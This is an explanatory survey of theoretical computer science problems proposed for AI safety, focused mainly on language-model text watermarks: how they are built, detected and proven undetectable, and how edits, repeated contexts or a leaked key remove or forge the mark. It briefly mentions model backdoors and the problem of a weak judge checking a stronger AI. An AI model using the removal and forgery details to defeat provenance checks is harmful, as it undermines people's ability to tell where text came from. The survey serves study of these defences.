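# Theoretical computer science research problems proposed for AI safety

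## Who proposed these problems, and the theory they use

Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of what computers can do with limited time, memory or information. Since 2018 a few theorists have posed problems of this kind about AI safety. They want theorems about how people can recognise, inspect, check or predict an AI system they do not fully understand.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei at OpenAI made the first well-known proposal, which was to have two AIs debate in front of a weaker judge. Christiano, a complexity theorist by training, left to found the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, and later moved to the US government's AI Safety Institute. Irving went to Google DeepMind and then to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests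 advanced models and funds research. Scott Aaronson, who had spent most of his career on quantum computing, took a year's leave at OpenAI in the spring of 2022 to work out what theory could do for safety, and stayed for two years. According to *Theory and AI Alignment*, the text of a talk he gave in October 2025, he now runs a group on the subject at the University of Texas at Austin, with a three-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Boaz Barak, a complexity theorist and cryptographer at Harvard who has worked on watermarking, also took a post at OpenAI.

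Five problems recur in their work:

1. Can the maker of a model put a statistical signal (a watermark) into its output that the holder of a key can detect, even after someone edits or translates the text?
2. Can anyone find or remove a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour in a model that a secret trigger switches on?
3. Given a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is there a short proof that the network never produces a certain bad output?
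4. How can a weak but trusted judge check an answer from a stronger, untrusted AI when checking it directly would cost too much?
5. What can a theorem establish about a model's behaviour on inputs unlike anything in its training data?

Aaronson wants theorems because he sees progress in AI safety as "almost entirely empirical". Researchers have learned a great deal about training models to behave, tricking them into misbehaving and looking inside them, but he describes their method as trying things, seeing what works and publishing bar charts. The fear is that methods supported only by past success will fail against a superintelligence, when they matter most. Three years earlier, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he argued more generally that scientists need either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory to find out when they are wrong, and that alignment research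 had long had neither. Models such as GPT-3 then made experiments possible. The theory is still mostly missing, and he says he has no systematic plan for supplying it, only a collection of problems where it might help.

If its assumptions hold, a theorem about every efficient adversary applies even to adversaries that nobody has built yet, which experiments cannot test.

Public funding has followed through the Alignment Project, an international fund that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners launched in 2025. The fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. Its named research areas include complexity theory and learning theory. The institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists open questions in complexity theory about debate, backdoors and machine-checkable informal arguments.

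### Easy problems and hard ones

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length $n$. Schoolbook multiplication of two $n$-digit numbers takes about $n^2$ steps, or 10,000 for hundred-digit numbers. Trying every setting of $n$ on-off switches takes $2^n$ steps, or about $10^{30}$ for a hundred switches. A supercomputer doing $10^{18}$ steps a second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. Theorists use "efficient" to mean polynomial time. This definition has been useful, though it only loosely matches what is feasible in practice, since $n^{100}$ is also a polynomial.

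P is the class of yes-or-no questions that computers can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class where every "yes" has a certificate, a short string that an efficient algorithm can use to confirm the answer. The standard example is 3-SAT. The input is a list of clauses such as "$x$ or not-$y$ or $z$", and the question is whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies all the clauses. A satisfying choice is the certificate, which is easy to check but may be hard to find. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

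In coNP, the "no" answers have certificates. For example, if the question is whether a list of clauses is impossible to satisfy, one choice of values that satisfies them all proves the answer is "no", but nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would confirm every true "yes". Safety claims tend to have the same structure. One bad input refutes the claim "no input makes this network do something terrible", but a proof of that claim might be enormously long.

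PSPACE is thought to be larger still. It contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game that lasts at most $n$ moves. A computer can play through one line at a time and reuse the same memory for each. A written-out winning strategy would need a reply to every possible sequence of opposing moves, which is far too many for a short certificate. P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE, but nobody has proved that any two of the three differ.

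All of these classes concern the worst case. If P and NP differ, no efficient algorithm solves *every* instance of 3-SAT, but one might still solve nearly all the instances that come up. Factoring also varies in difficulty. It is often easy to find a factor of a random whole number, since half of them are even, but the product of two random thousand-bit primes seems to be hard to factor almost every time. Cryptographers need this typical-case hardness because they pick their keys at random and most keys have to be secure. A trained neural network doesn't fit the worst case or the typical case well, because no adversary designed it to be inscrutable and it is not random.

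### Keys, signatures and the next word

A pseudorandom function takes a secret key and an input, and returns an output that looks random to any efficient algorithm without the key. For example, a lottery could draw each day's number by feeding the date into such a function. The operator, who has the key, can recompute any draw, but a gambler who has watched a thousand draws still predicts the next one no better than chance. Cryptographers define this precisely with a game in which an efficient tester queries a box that contains either the keyed function or a table of truly random values, then guesses which. The function is pseudorandom if the tester's success rate exceeds one half only by an amount that shrinks faster than $1/k^c$ for every constant $c$, where $k$ is the length of the key.

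Language models also depend on a random draw. They produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and then ordinary software picks one. Suppose that after "The cat sat on the" the probabilities are 0.6 for "mat", 0.3 for "sofa" and 0.1 for "roof". The software draws a number between 0 and 1. It prints "mat" if the number is below 0.6, "sofa" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "roof" if it is higher. A setting called temperature controls how even the probabilities are, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token. At any higher temperature it needs a random number, which Aaronson's watermark generates with a pseudorandom function.

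A digital signature uses two keys. For example, a software company signs an update with a secret key, and every phone checks the signature with a public one. The scheme is secure if no efficient forger can produce a valid signature on a new message, even after obtaining signatures on many messages of their own choosing. This asymmetry, where anyone can check a signature but only the holder of the secret key can create one, is also useful to someone who wants to plant a backdoor that nobody else can open.

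### Interactive proofs

Suppose a friend claims that two brands of cola taste different, but you can't tell them apart. You flip a coin out of your friend's sight, pour one brand accordingly, and ask which it is. If the colas differ, your friend answers correctly every time. If they don't, your friend is guessing and has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. Twenty correct answers therefore convince you that the colas differ, even though you can't taste the difference yourself.

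In this theory, the friend is the prover, who is powerful but untrusted, and you are the verifier, who is weak but trusted. Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted. Soundness means that no strategy lets a prover get a false claim accepted, except with small probability. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a polynomial-time verifier who can flip coins and ask questions can check any claim in PSPACE, including who wins the board game above.

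In AI, however, many of the computations that people want to check depend on human judgment or a large database, which no one can write out as a circuit. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) models these sources as an oracle, which a computation can query but not inspect. A proof system relativizes if its completeness and soundness hold for every oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. Its proof has to rewrite the computation as algebra, and no one can do that to a human judge. Guan and colleagues note that efficient verification is impossible for arbitrary computations with an oracle, so any protocol for this setting needs an extra condition, such as one honest prover.

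### Hardness assumptions in December 2026

Pseudorandom functions and signatures both depend on hardness assumptions, which are unproved statements that no efficient algorithm solves a certain problem. For many public-key schemes, cryptographers can prove that an efficient attack would give an efficient solution to some mathematical problem. The security engineer Ryan Hurst (2026) explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that how hard that problem is remains open. The grounds for believing such assumptions are weaker than outsiders might expect. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives three reasons for believing P ≠ NP: many people have looked for a fast algorithm and failed, a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would make all of NP easy, and the writer personally thinks P ≠ NP.

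One such belief failed in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which dates from 1999, was the statement that for some constant $c > 0$ every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on $n$ variables. A stronger version, SETH, put the cost of related problems close to that of trying every possibility. Fortnow had judged in 2016, in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, that assumptions like SETH might not be true but that computer scientists would be unlikely to disprove them soon. Ten years later OpenAI published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in time

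$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

up to a polynomial factor, with a proof that a computer had checked. Anthropic (2026), in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, followed with its own refutation, which an internal Claude model had found.

The improvement grows very slowly with the number of variables, $n$. If the hidden constant in the formula is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the exponent is about $0.97n$ for a million variables and falls to $n/2$ only when $n$ reaches $2^{256}$. A subexponential running time can also be too long to be practical. The function $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ is subexponential, but at $n = 10{,}000$ it equals $2^{100}$, which is the 40,000 years of supercomputing mentioned earlier, while $n^2$ is only a hundred million.

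The refutation of ETH removes the support for a family of precise lower bounds. Under ETH, no algorithm could find $k$ mutually connected points in a network of $n$ points much faster than by trying every group of $k$. That may still be true, but the argument for it no longer holds. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow lists what the new algorithm does not change. It gives nothing new for the Traveling Salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables, and it is far from a subexponential algorithm for all of NP. The conjecture that P ≠ NP has not been refuted. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that he lowered his confidence in it from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% when AI proved an algebraic analogue.

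Most definitions in cryptography require only that attacks take more than polynomial time, so the loss of ETH does not contradict them, but it has led to new attacks. Within days, researchers in Bochum, including Akshima and Kiltz, posted a subexponential algorithm for the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves, as kjfriedo reported in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*. Many signatures in use today depend on that problem. On December 2, the US National Security Agency urged a faster move away from current public-key systems, citing undisclosed discoveries by AI companies. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) infers that the common 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst is less sure, since the algorithms the agency still accepts are the ones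 it already recommended in 2025. British officials confirmed a discovery but saw "no immediate threat", according to a report that Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Even a complete break of elliptic curves would not rule out secure signatures, because theorists can build them from any one-way function, which is a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs.

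Lattice cryptography matters more for the problems in AI safety, particularly for backdoors. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the basic problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two of them. *On Lattices, Learning with Errors* (2024), the reposted text of a 2005 paper by Oded Regev, records the conjecture that no efficient classical algorithm can approximate this distance to within any polynomial factor. Regev connected that worst-case problem to a typical-case one, learning with errors (LWE), in which the task is to recover secret numbers from equations that are slightly wrong. For example, if the secret numbers are 4 and 7, the sum $3 \cdot 4 + 17 \cdot 7$ leaves 16 modulo 23, but the published equation gives 17. School algebra would recover the numbers from exact equations, but when there are hundreds of unknowns, the small errors accumulate during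 elimination and obscure the answer.

Engineers prefer structured lattices, which have extra algebraic symmetry, because they save space. On November 30 it emerged that this symmetry makes some of them easier to attack. Anthropic had found a quantum algorithm for certain structured versions of LWE that runs in quasi-polynomial time, about $n^{\log n}$, which is more than any polynomial but far less than $2^n$. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, written before the paper was out, concluded that the structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes more narrowly that the attack covers only some versions and would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations against the smallest standard key sizes. Keegan Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions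 about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, accordingly advises users of the current standards to change nothing for now. Classical attacks on structured lattices also exist, and they build on the refutation of ETH. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, a derivation that ChatGPT wrote under his prompting, finds no realistic size at which such an attack would outperform the older ones.

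Anthropic reported no better attack, classical or quantum, on mainstream systems based on unstructured LWE, and the review group counts that as meaningful evidence for their security. As before, the evidence is a failed search for attacks, though this time the searcher was stronger. The best-known theorem on undetectable backdoors uses a continuous relative of unstructured LWE. It also uses the planted clique problem, which is to find a large group of mutually connected points that someone has hidden in a random network. Brute force over small groups solves planted clique in quasi-polynomial time, so the assumption is only that the problem takes more than polynomial time.

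Pseudorandom functions exist if any one-way function does, and they need none of the algebraic structure that the attacks on curves and lattices exploit. The refutation of ETH in principle weakens the security of some of them. An attacker can invert a function computed by a circuit of $s$ gates by writing the circuit as a 3-SAT problem with roughly $s$ variables. If $s is proportional to $n$, inversion now takes subexponential time, so the function cannot have fully exponential security. The watermarking theorems assume only the weaker claim that no polynomial-time attack exists, which the new algorithm does not refute.

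## How Aaronson's watermark marks text without changing its quality

Aaronson began work on watermarking in 2022 because most of the misuses of GPT he could think of, such as cheating on essays or mass-producing propaganda, depended on hiding GPT's involvement. His watermark only replaces the random numbers used to pick each token with pseudorandom ones, and it needs no record of the output. OpenAI could instead have stored everything its models wrote and searched the store later, but Aaronson saw two problems with that. Checking whether GPT wrote a text could reveal what other people had been using GPT for, and a match would prove little for a text like the first hundred prime numbers, which anyone would write the same way.

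### Picking the next token

The developer holds a secret key. At each step, software applies a pseudorandom function to the key, the last few tokens and each candidate $i$ for the next token, which gives every candidate a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1. Each candidate also has a probability $p_i$, assigned by the network. Aaronson told the podcaster Daniel Filan that his version used runs of five tokens, meaning four tokens of context plus the candidate.

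If all the candidates were equally likely, the software could just output the one with the largest $r_i$, and the choice would look random to anyone without the key. Unequal probabilities call for a handicap, so the rule is to output the token with the largest value of

$$r_i^{1/p_i}.$$

Raising a number below 1 to a high power makes it much smaller, so an unlikely token wins only if its $r_i$ is very close to 1. In the earlier example, "The cat sat on the", suppose the function returns these numbers:

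| Token | $p_i$ | $r_i$ | $r_i^{1/p_i}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.315 |
| sofa | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.475 |
| roof | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.028 |

The software prints "sofa". "Roof" would have needed an $r$ above 0.93 to win.

The choice of word works like a lottery in which "mat" holds six tickets, "sofa" three and "roof" one. If every ticket gets its own random number and the highest number wins, "mat" wins six times in ten. The exponent gives "mat" the same chance of winning with one random number as it would have with six tickets.

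For the proof, suppose the $r_i$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and write $x_i = r_i^{1/p_i}$. Then $x_i$ is at most $x$ exactly when $r_i$ is at most $x^{p_i}$, which happens with probability $x^{p_i}$. Differentiating gives $x_i$ the density $p_i x^{p_i-1}$. Token $i$ wins with the value $x$ if all the other tokens fall below $x$. The probability of that is the product of $x^{p_j}$ over the other tokens, which equals $x^{1-p_i}$ because the probabilities add up to 1. So

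$$\Pr[\text{token } i \text{ wins}] = \int_0^1 p_i x^{p_i-1}\cdot x^{1-p_i}\,dx = \int_0^1 p_i\,dx = p_i.$$

The rule therefore picks each token with exactly the probability the network assigned to it. Taking logarithms turns the rule into a known sampling trick, which adds noise from the Gumbel distribution to each $\ln p_i$ and picks the token with the largest sum. This is why the watermark is usually called the Gumbel scheme.

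The real $r_i$ are only pseudorandom, but marked text is still not noticeably worse, at least as long as the inputs to the pseudorandom function never repeat. If it were, an efficient program that graded text could distinguish the function's outputs from random numbers without the key, which the definition of a pseudorandom function rules out.

Many people find it hard to accept that a watermark can leave the quality of text unchanged. When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would mark Claude's text with a scheme from the same family as Aaronson's, the technology blogger John Gruber wrote that he did not see how word choices could carry a detectable signal without affecting the meaning. Aaronson answers in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that the software was going to pick one of many possible texts at random anyway, so there was never an original text to damage. At Meta, Sander, Chang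 and colleagues (2026) built a watermark on the Gumbel scheme, described in *TextSeal*, and collected 6,000 side-by-side judgments in five languages, which showed no perceptible loss of quality.

### Detecting the mark

To test a text, the key-holder recomputes $r$ for each token that appears in it and adds up

$$\ln\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

This takes neither the prompt nor the network's probabilities, which is fortunate, since someone checking an essay has neither.

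In unmarked text, the writer chose the words without regard to the key, so each $r$ is uniform and $\ln(1/(1-r))$ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and variance 1.

In marked text the $r$ of the winning token tends to be high. The integrand in the proof, $p_i$, does not depend on $x$, so the winning value is uniform whichever token wins. If that token had probability $p$, its $r$ is a uniform number raised to the power $p$, with density $\frac1p r^{1/p-1}$. Its average score, after integration by parts, is

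$$\int_0^1 \ln\frac{1}{1-r}\cdot\frac1p\, r^{1/p-1}\,dr = \int_0^1 \frac{1-r^{1/p}}{1-r}\,dr = H_{1/p}.$$

When $1/p$ is a whole number $m$, the fraction in the second integral is $1 + r + \dots + r^{m-1}$, and integrating term by term gives the harmonic number $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1m$. A marked token scores 1 on average if it was certain, 1.5 if its probability was one half, and about 2.08 if it was one quarter. When $1/p$ is not a whole number, *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024) evaluates the integral using the digamma function, which extends the harmonic numbers beyond whole numbers.

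For a text of 100 tokens, each chosen from four equally likely options, the average score is about 208 with the watermark (standard deviation 12) and 100 without it (standard deviation 10). A detector that flags every score above 150 wrongly flags about six unmarked texts in a million and misses fewer than one marked text in a million.

The false-alarm figure comes from the exact distribution of the unmarked score, a gamma distribution. The usual bell-curve approximation puts 150 at five standard deviations above the mean and predicts about three false alarms in ten million, a twentieth of the exact rate. An error that large matters to a student accused of cheating. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) ran detectors on 100,000 Wikipedia passages with ten different keys. They found far more false alarms than the bell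 curve predicts and recommend the exact test.

### Why predictable text carries no signal

If the network gives the next token a probability of 1, the rule outputs that token whatever its $r$ is, so the score is the same as for unmarked text. If the probability is close to 1, marking raises the score only slightly. Aaronson gave Filan the example "The ball rolls down the", where GPT gave "hill" a probability above 99%. At exactly 99%, the average score for "hill" is about 1.006 with the watermark and 1 without it.

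Entropy measures how uncertain the choice of the next token is. For one token, it is the sum of $p_i \ln(1/p_i)$ over the candidates, which is 0 when one token is certain and $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ when four are equally likely. Fernandez and colleagues proved that marking raises a text's expected score by at least $\pi^2/6 - 1$ (about 0.64) times the text's total entropy.

The length needed follows from a race between signal and noise. Over $n$ tokens with average entropy $H$, the signal grows in proportion to $nH$, but the random variation in the score grows only as $\sqrt n$. Aaronson's theorem is that a detector with error probability $\delta$ needs a number of tokens proportional to

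$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{H^2}.$$

The number of tokens needed to detect the watermark grows only logarithmically as the allowed error probability shrinks, but it grows much faster as entropy falls. Suppose only one token in ten is a free choice among four and the rest are certain. A thousand tokens then score about 1,108 with the watermark and 1,000 without it, with a standard deviation of 32. To stand out as clearly as a text made up of 100 free choices, this text needs 10,000 tokens, only 1,000 of which carry any signal.

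The detector needs so many tokens largely because it adds up the noise from the 9,000 useless ones. Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, proved that any scheme of this kind that preserves the probabilities needs at least about $\ln(1/\delta)/H$ tokens. He also designed a scoring rule that comes close to this limit when every token is slightly uncertain, but in brief tests on real language it did slightly worse than Aaronson's rule. For text in which some tokens are free choices and others are certain, he suggests using a rough substitute for the original model to find the tokens worth counting. In the example, this would reduce the number of tokens needed from 10,000 to about 1,000. Sander and colleagues similarly weight each token by its entropy, as estimated by a smaller model.

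Ordinary prose seems to have enough entropy for the watermark to be detected. Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens gave a reasonable signal in the prototype that the engineer Hendrik Kirchner built at OpenAI. Raising the temperature makes detection much easier, since it flattens the probabilities. In one of Fernandez and colleagues' tests on a chatbot, with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, the detector caught 35% of marked answers at temperature 0.8 and 77% at 1.1.

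Aaronson thinks most computer code has plenty of entropy, because programmers can choose variable names and spacing, or write $a+b$ as $b+a$. A reader of his blog objected that automatic formatters remove the variation in spacing and that models copy the conventions of the surrounding code. Anthropic also expects a sparser mark in code than in some other kinds of text (*How Claude’s text watermark works*, 2026). A low score never proves that a human wrote something, so Lattimore's detector has only two outputs, "watermarked" and "unknown".

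### The secret key and repeated contexts

The developer has to keep only the key secret and can publish the pseudorandom function and the scoring rule. Someone who obtained the key could change words in a watermarked text until its score dropped below the threshold, or write something vile that scores as the developer's own output.

Filan raised with Aaronson a drawback of keeping the key secret. If police ask a company whether its model helped write a terrorist's letter, they have to trust the company to run the test honestly. Aaronson would have preferred a scheme like a digital signature, in which anyone could detect the mark and only the key-holder could insert it, but he did not know how to build one.

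When the same four tokens recur, the function gives each candidate the same $r$ value as before. *Mark My Words* (2023) points out that a user who enters the same prompt twice therefore gets the same answer twice. Within a single answer, a recurring phrase pushes the software towards the same continuation each time, and the text can get stuck in a loop. Fernandez and colleagues found that very short contexts made some output unusable for this reason. Longer contexts recur less often, but changing one word then alters the $r$ values of more of the tokens after it.

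The proof above therefore covers each token on its own, but it covers the whole text only if no context repeats. A developer can restore the guarantee for a whole answer by keeping a list of the contexts already used and switching to ordinary random numbers when one repeats. That doesn't help a user who wants a second, different answer to the same prompt. Aaronson suggested solving this by mixing in some truly random choices, which weakens the signal. Sander and colleagues instead switch at random between two keys and have the detector combine the scores for both.

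Repetition can also cause false alarms, because a phrase that happens to score high does so every time it appears. Fernandez and colleagues show an unmarked passage, full of repeated formatting, that a detector for a related watermark scored very high. By the detector's statistics, only one unmarked text in $10^{21}$ should score that high. They fix this by scoring each distinct run of tokens only once. With that change and the exact test, the false-alarm rate in their Wikipedia experiment matched the theory.

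### A watermark that does change the probabilities

A few months after Aaronson devised his watermark, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published a simpler one in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A function of the previous token splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software adds a constant $\delta$ to the network's raw score for each green token, then samples as usual. This multiplies a green token's odds against any red one by $e^\delta$. To detect the mark, the key-holder counts green tokens. In one of their examples, a 36-token passage contained 28 green tokens, when 9 would be expected by chance. The probability of a count that high occurring by chance is about $6 \times 10^{-14}$.

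With $\delta = 2$, the odds change by a factor of about 7.4. If "sofa" is green and "mat" and "roof" are red, the probability of "sofa" rises from 0.3 to 0.76. These shifts do not cancel out over many random splits. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and always fall on opposite lists. The more likely token is then chosen only 77% of the time on average, whereas under Aaronson's rule it would be chosen 90% of the time.

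The distortion from Kirchenbauer's method lowered scores on Fernandez and colleagues' benchmarks of mathematics, programming and factual questions. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 20.5% without a watermark, 20.4% to 20.5% with Aaronson's, and 19.1% with Kirchenbauer's. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the averages were 32.6%, 32.6% to 32.7%, and 32.1% to 32.2%. But Kirchenbauer's method lets the developer strengthen the mark by raising $\delta$, even where the text is fairly predictable. At the strongest setting in the chatbot test, the detector caught 88% of answers. The developer can strengthen Aaronson's mark only by raising the temperature, which also changes the text.

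## What watermarks can and cannot guarantee

Aaronson's rule picks each token with the probability the network gave it, so a marked answer is as good as an unmarked one. That doesn't settle whether anyone can notice the mark, remove it or fake it. People often run four separate properties together:

- Unchanged quality: any single answer from the marked model has the same distribution as an answer from the original.
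- Undetectability: no efficient user who lacks the key can tell the marked model from the original, even after asking for many answers.
- Robustness: the key-holder can still find the mark after someone edits the text.
- Unforgeability: nobody who lacks the key can produce text that passes for the model's.

A scheme can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a scheme has quality and robustness but is easy to detect if the developer draws one long list of random numbers, keeps it as the key and reuses it for every answer. Any single answer has the same distribution as unwatermarked text, and the mark survives heavy editing because the detector can line the text up against the list. However, *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) points out that the first number on the list influences the first word of every answer, so someone who asks for a hundred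 poems will see certain opening words too often.

### An undetectable watermark

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, defined undetectability with a game like the one for pseudorandom functions. An efficient tester $D$ can send any prompts it likes to two boxes. One box holds the original model. The other holds either the original again or the marked version, $\text{Wat}_{sk}$, which uses a secret key $sk$. The watermark is undetectable if, for every efficient tester,

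$$\left|\Pr[D^{\text{Model},\,\text{Model}} = 1] - \Pr[D^{\text{Model},\,\text{Wat}_{sk}} = 1]\right| \le \text{negl}(\lambda).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the security parameter, which sets the key length, and $\text{negl}(\lambda)$ is negligible in the same sense as for pseudorandom functions. Quality is unchanged by the same argument as for Aaronson's scheme.

A model that never inserts a mark also meets this definition, so the scheme must also be sound and complete. It is sound if the detector has only a negligible chance of flagging any text written independently of the key. Completeness is harder to define, because no detector can find a mark in an answer the model was certain to give. Christ, Gunn and Zamir therefore measure the empirical entropy of each answer $x$, which is $-\log_2 \Pr[\text{Model}(\text{prompt}) = x]$. An answer that the model gives one time in 1,024 has 10 bits of empirical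 entropy. The scheme is $b(L)$-complete if there is only a negligible chance that an answer of length $L$ has at least $b(L)$ bits and the detector misses it.

They prove that if one-way functions exist, every language model has a watermark that is undetectable, sound and $O(\lambda\sqrt{L})$-complete, where $L$ is the length of the text in binary digits. A second theorem gives the same guarantee when the detector sees only an excerpt, provided the excerpt has enough entropy.

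The construction fixes the problem of repeated contexts in Aaronson's scheme. The software begins each answer with truly random choices and adds up their empirical entropy. Once the total reaches $\lambda$ bits, another answer is very unlikely to begin the same way, so the opening can serve as the answer's label $r$. From then on, the random number for position $j$ is a pseudorandom function of $r$ and $j$. The detector doesn't know where the opening ended, so it tries every possible opening and checks whether the rest of the text scores suspiciously high. If a prompt has only one possible answer, the total never reaches $\lambda$ and the software inserts no mark.

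This guarantee requires long texts. GPT-4's vocabulary needs about 17 binary digits per token, and realistic text has roughly one bit of entropy per word. If the hidden constant is 1, each token carries one bit of entropy, and $\lambda$ is only 40, the theorem applies to texts of about 27,000 tokens or more. Aaronson's prototype gave a reasonable signal after a few hundred tokens, but with weaker guarantees. Christ, Gunn and Zamir also describe a simpler scheme that needs only $6\lambda$ bits of entropy, or 240 in this example, but its false-alarm rate is no longer negligible.

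The mark is also fragile, because changing a single word in the opening changes $r$ and every random number that the detector computes from it.

### Codes that survive editing

Every scheme that computes its random numbers from the preceding text has the same trade-off as Aaronson's. Short contexts recur, which repeats the random numbers, while long contexts are more likely to be broken by edits. If an editor changes one token in five at random, a run of five tokens survives intact 33% of the time, and a run of twenty survives 1% of the time.

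Christ and Gunn avoided the trade-off with a pseudorandom code, a type of error-correcting code. Error-correcting codes add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it from a noisy line. In a pseudorandom code, the codewords also look like random bits to any efficient observer without the key, but the key-holder can recognise them even when they are damaged. The software uses a fresh codeword in place of the random bits for each answer. When the text is written in binary, each bit tends to match the codeword bit in the same position, as far as the network's probabilities allow. The text is therefore a damaged copy of the codeword, and editing damages it further.

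The key is a list of small sets of positions. In a clean codeword, each set contains an even number of ones, though the encoder then flips some bits at random to hide this. The detector counts how many of the sets pass this parity check. An unrelated string passes about half of them. If each bit is wrong with probability $\eta$, a check on $t$ positions passes with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac{(1-2\eta)^t}{2}.$$

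If each check covers $t = 10$ bits and one bit in ten is wrong, a check passes 55.4% of the time, which the detector can easily distinguish from 50% with ten thousand checks. If three bits in ten are wrong, the pass rate falls to 50.005%, and the detector would need billions of checks.

Checks that cover fewer positions withstand more noise, but an attacker can find them by trying every combination of positions. If the codeword has $n$ bits and each check covers three of them, the search takes about $n^3$ steps. Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, note that this attack works on the most robust version of an existing image watermark. Christ and Gunn chose checks that cover about $\log n$ positions, which raises the search to about $n^{\log n}$ steps. The resulting codes tolerate substitutions in any constant fraction of positions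 below one half. The watermark built on them tolerates random substitutions at any constant rate below one half and random deletions at any constant rate below 1, if the text has enough entropy and few repeated words.

The proof assumes that learning parity with noise (LPN), which is learning with errors modulo 2, is hard. Either LPN must resist every attack that runs in time $2^{O(\sqrt n)}$, or LPN and a problem called planted XOR must both resist every polynomial-time attack. In planted XOR, the task is to tell whether someone has hidden a few strings that add up to zero modulo 2 in a collection of random strings.

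*Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) describes a 2003 algorithm that solves LPN in time and samples of about $2^{O(n/\log n)}$. The algorithm is too slow to contradict the assumption. For $n = 10{,}000$, with constants of 1, its exponent is about 750, while the assumption concerns attacks with an exponent of 100. In an earlier version of their paper, Christ and Gunn assumed planted XOR was hard for a choice of parameters where a published theorem had shown it was easy. After an anonymous reviewer noticed, they changed the parameters without losing any results.

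People who edit watermarked text don't make random errors, and they may have seen many other marked texts. In *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes*, Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues (2024) observed that no existing code was guaranteed to withstand errors that depend on codewords the attacker has already seen. They showed how to convert Christ and Gunn's code into one with this guarantee, even when the attacker can query the detector. Guruswami and a co-author found other hardness assumptions that yield pseudorandom codes, so the approach doesn't depend on LPN.

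An attack taking about $n^{\log n}$ steps could still break all these codes, because each hides a structure of size $\log n$. Christ, Golowich and colleagues built a code without such a structure. They start from a standard code, shuffle the positions with a secret permutation, relabel the symbols at each position with other secret permutations, and add noise. Their "permuted codes conjecture" is that the result looks random. They show that leaving out any one of the three steps can make the code insecure. If the conjecture holds, the resulting watermark survives a constant rate of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even when the attacker has the detection key and unlimited computing power.

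That is much stronger than anything before it, but the conjecture is new and the watermark tolerates only a low rate of edits. When each token carries $\alpha$ bits of entropy, the tolerated rate is roughly $\alpha^7$, ignoring constants and logarithms. At half a bit per token, that is one edit in 128 tokens, and at a tenth of a bit, one in ten million.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) went back to Christ and Gunn's older assumption in *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors*. They use a randomised mapping that turns insertions and deletions into substitutions, which the older codes can handle. Their binary codes tolerate $n^{1-c}$ edits in $n$ bits for any constant $c$ above 0, so the tolerated share shrinks as the text gets longer. With $c = 1/2$, the codes tolerate 100 edits in 10,000 bits but only 1,000 in a million.

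### Forgery

In these papers, "public-key" means that anyone can insert the mark and only the key-holder can detect it, whereas Aaronson wanted the reverse. Christ and Gunn also come close to what he wanted, with a public algorithm that identifies which part of a text the model wrote and that no efficient forger can fool. The developer can use a secret, more conventional detector alongside it.

Robustness conflicts with unforgeability. If a mark survives small edits, someone can add the word "not" to a marked sentence and the result will still pass as the model's. Kodama, Diwan and colleagues (2025) raise a similar worry in *SimKey* about people who append harmful text to a marked passage.

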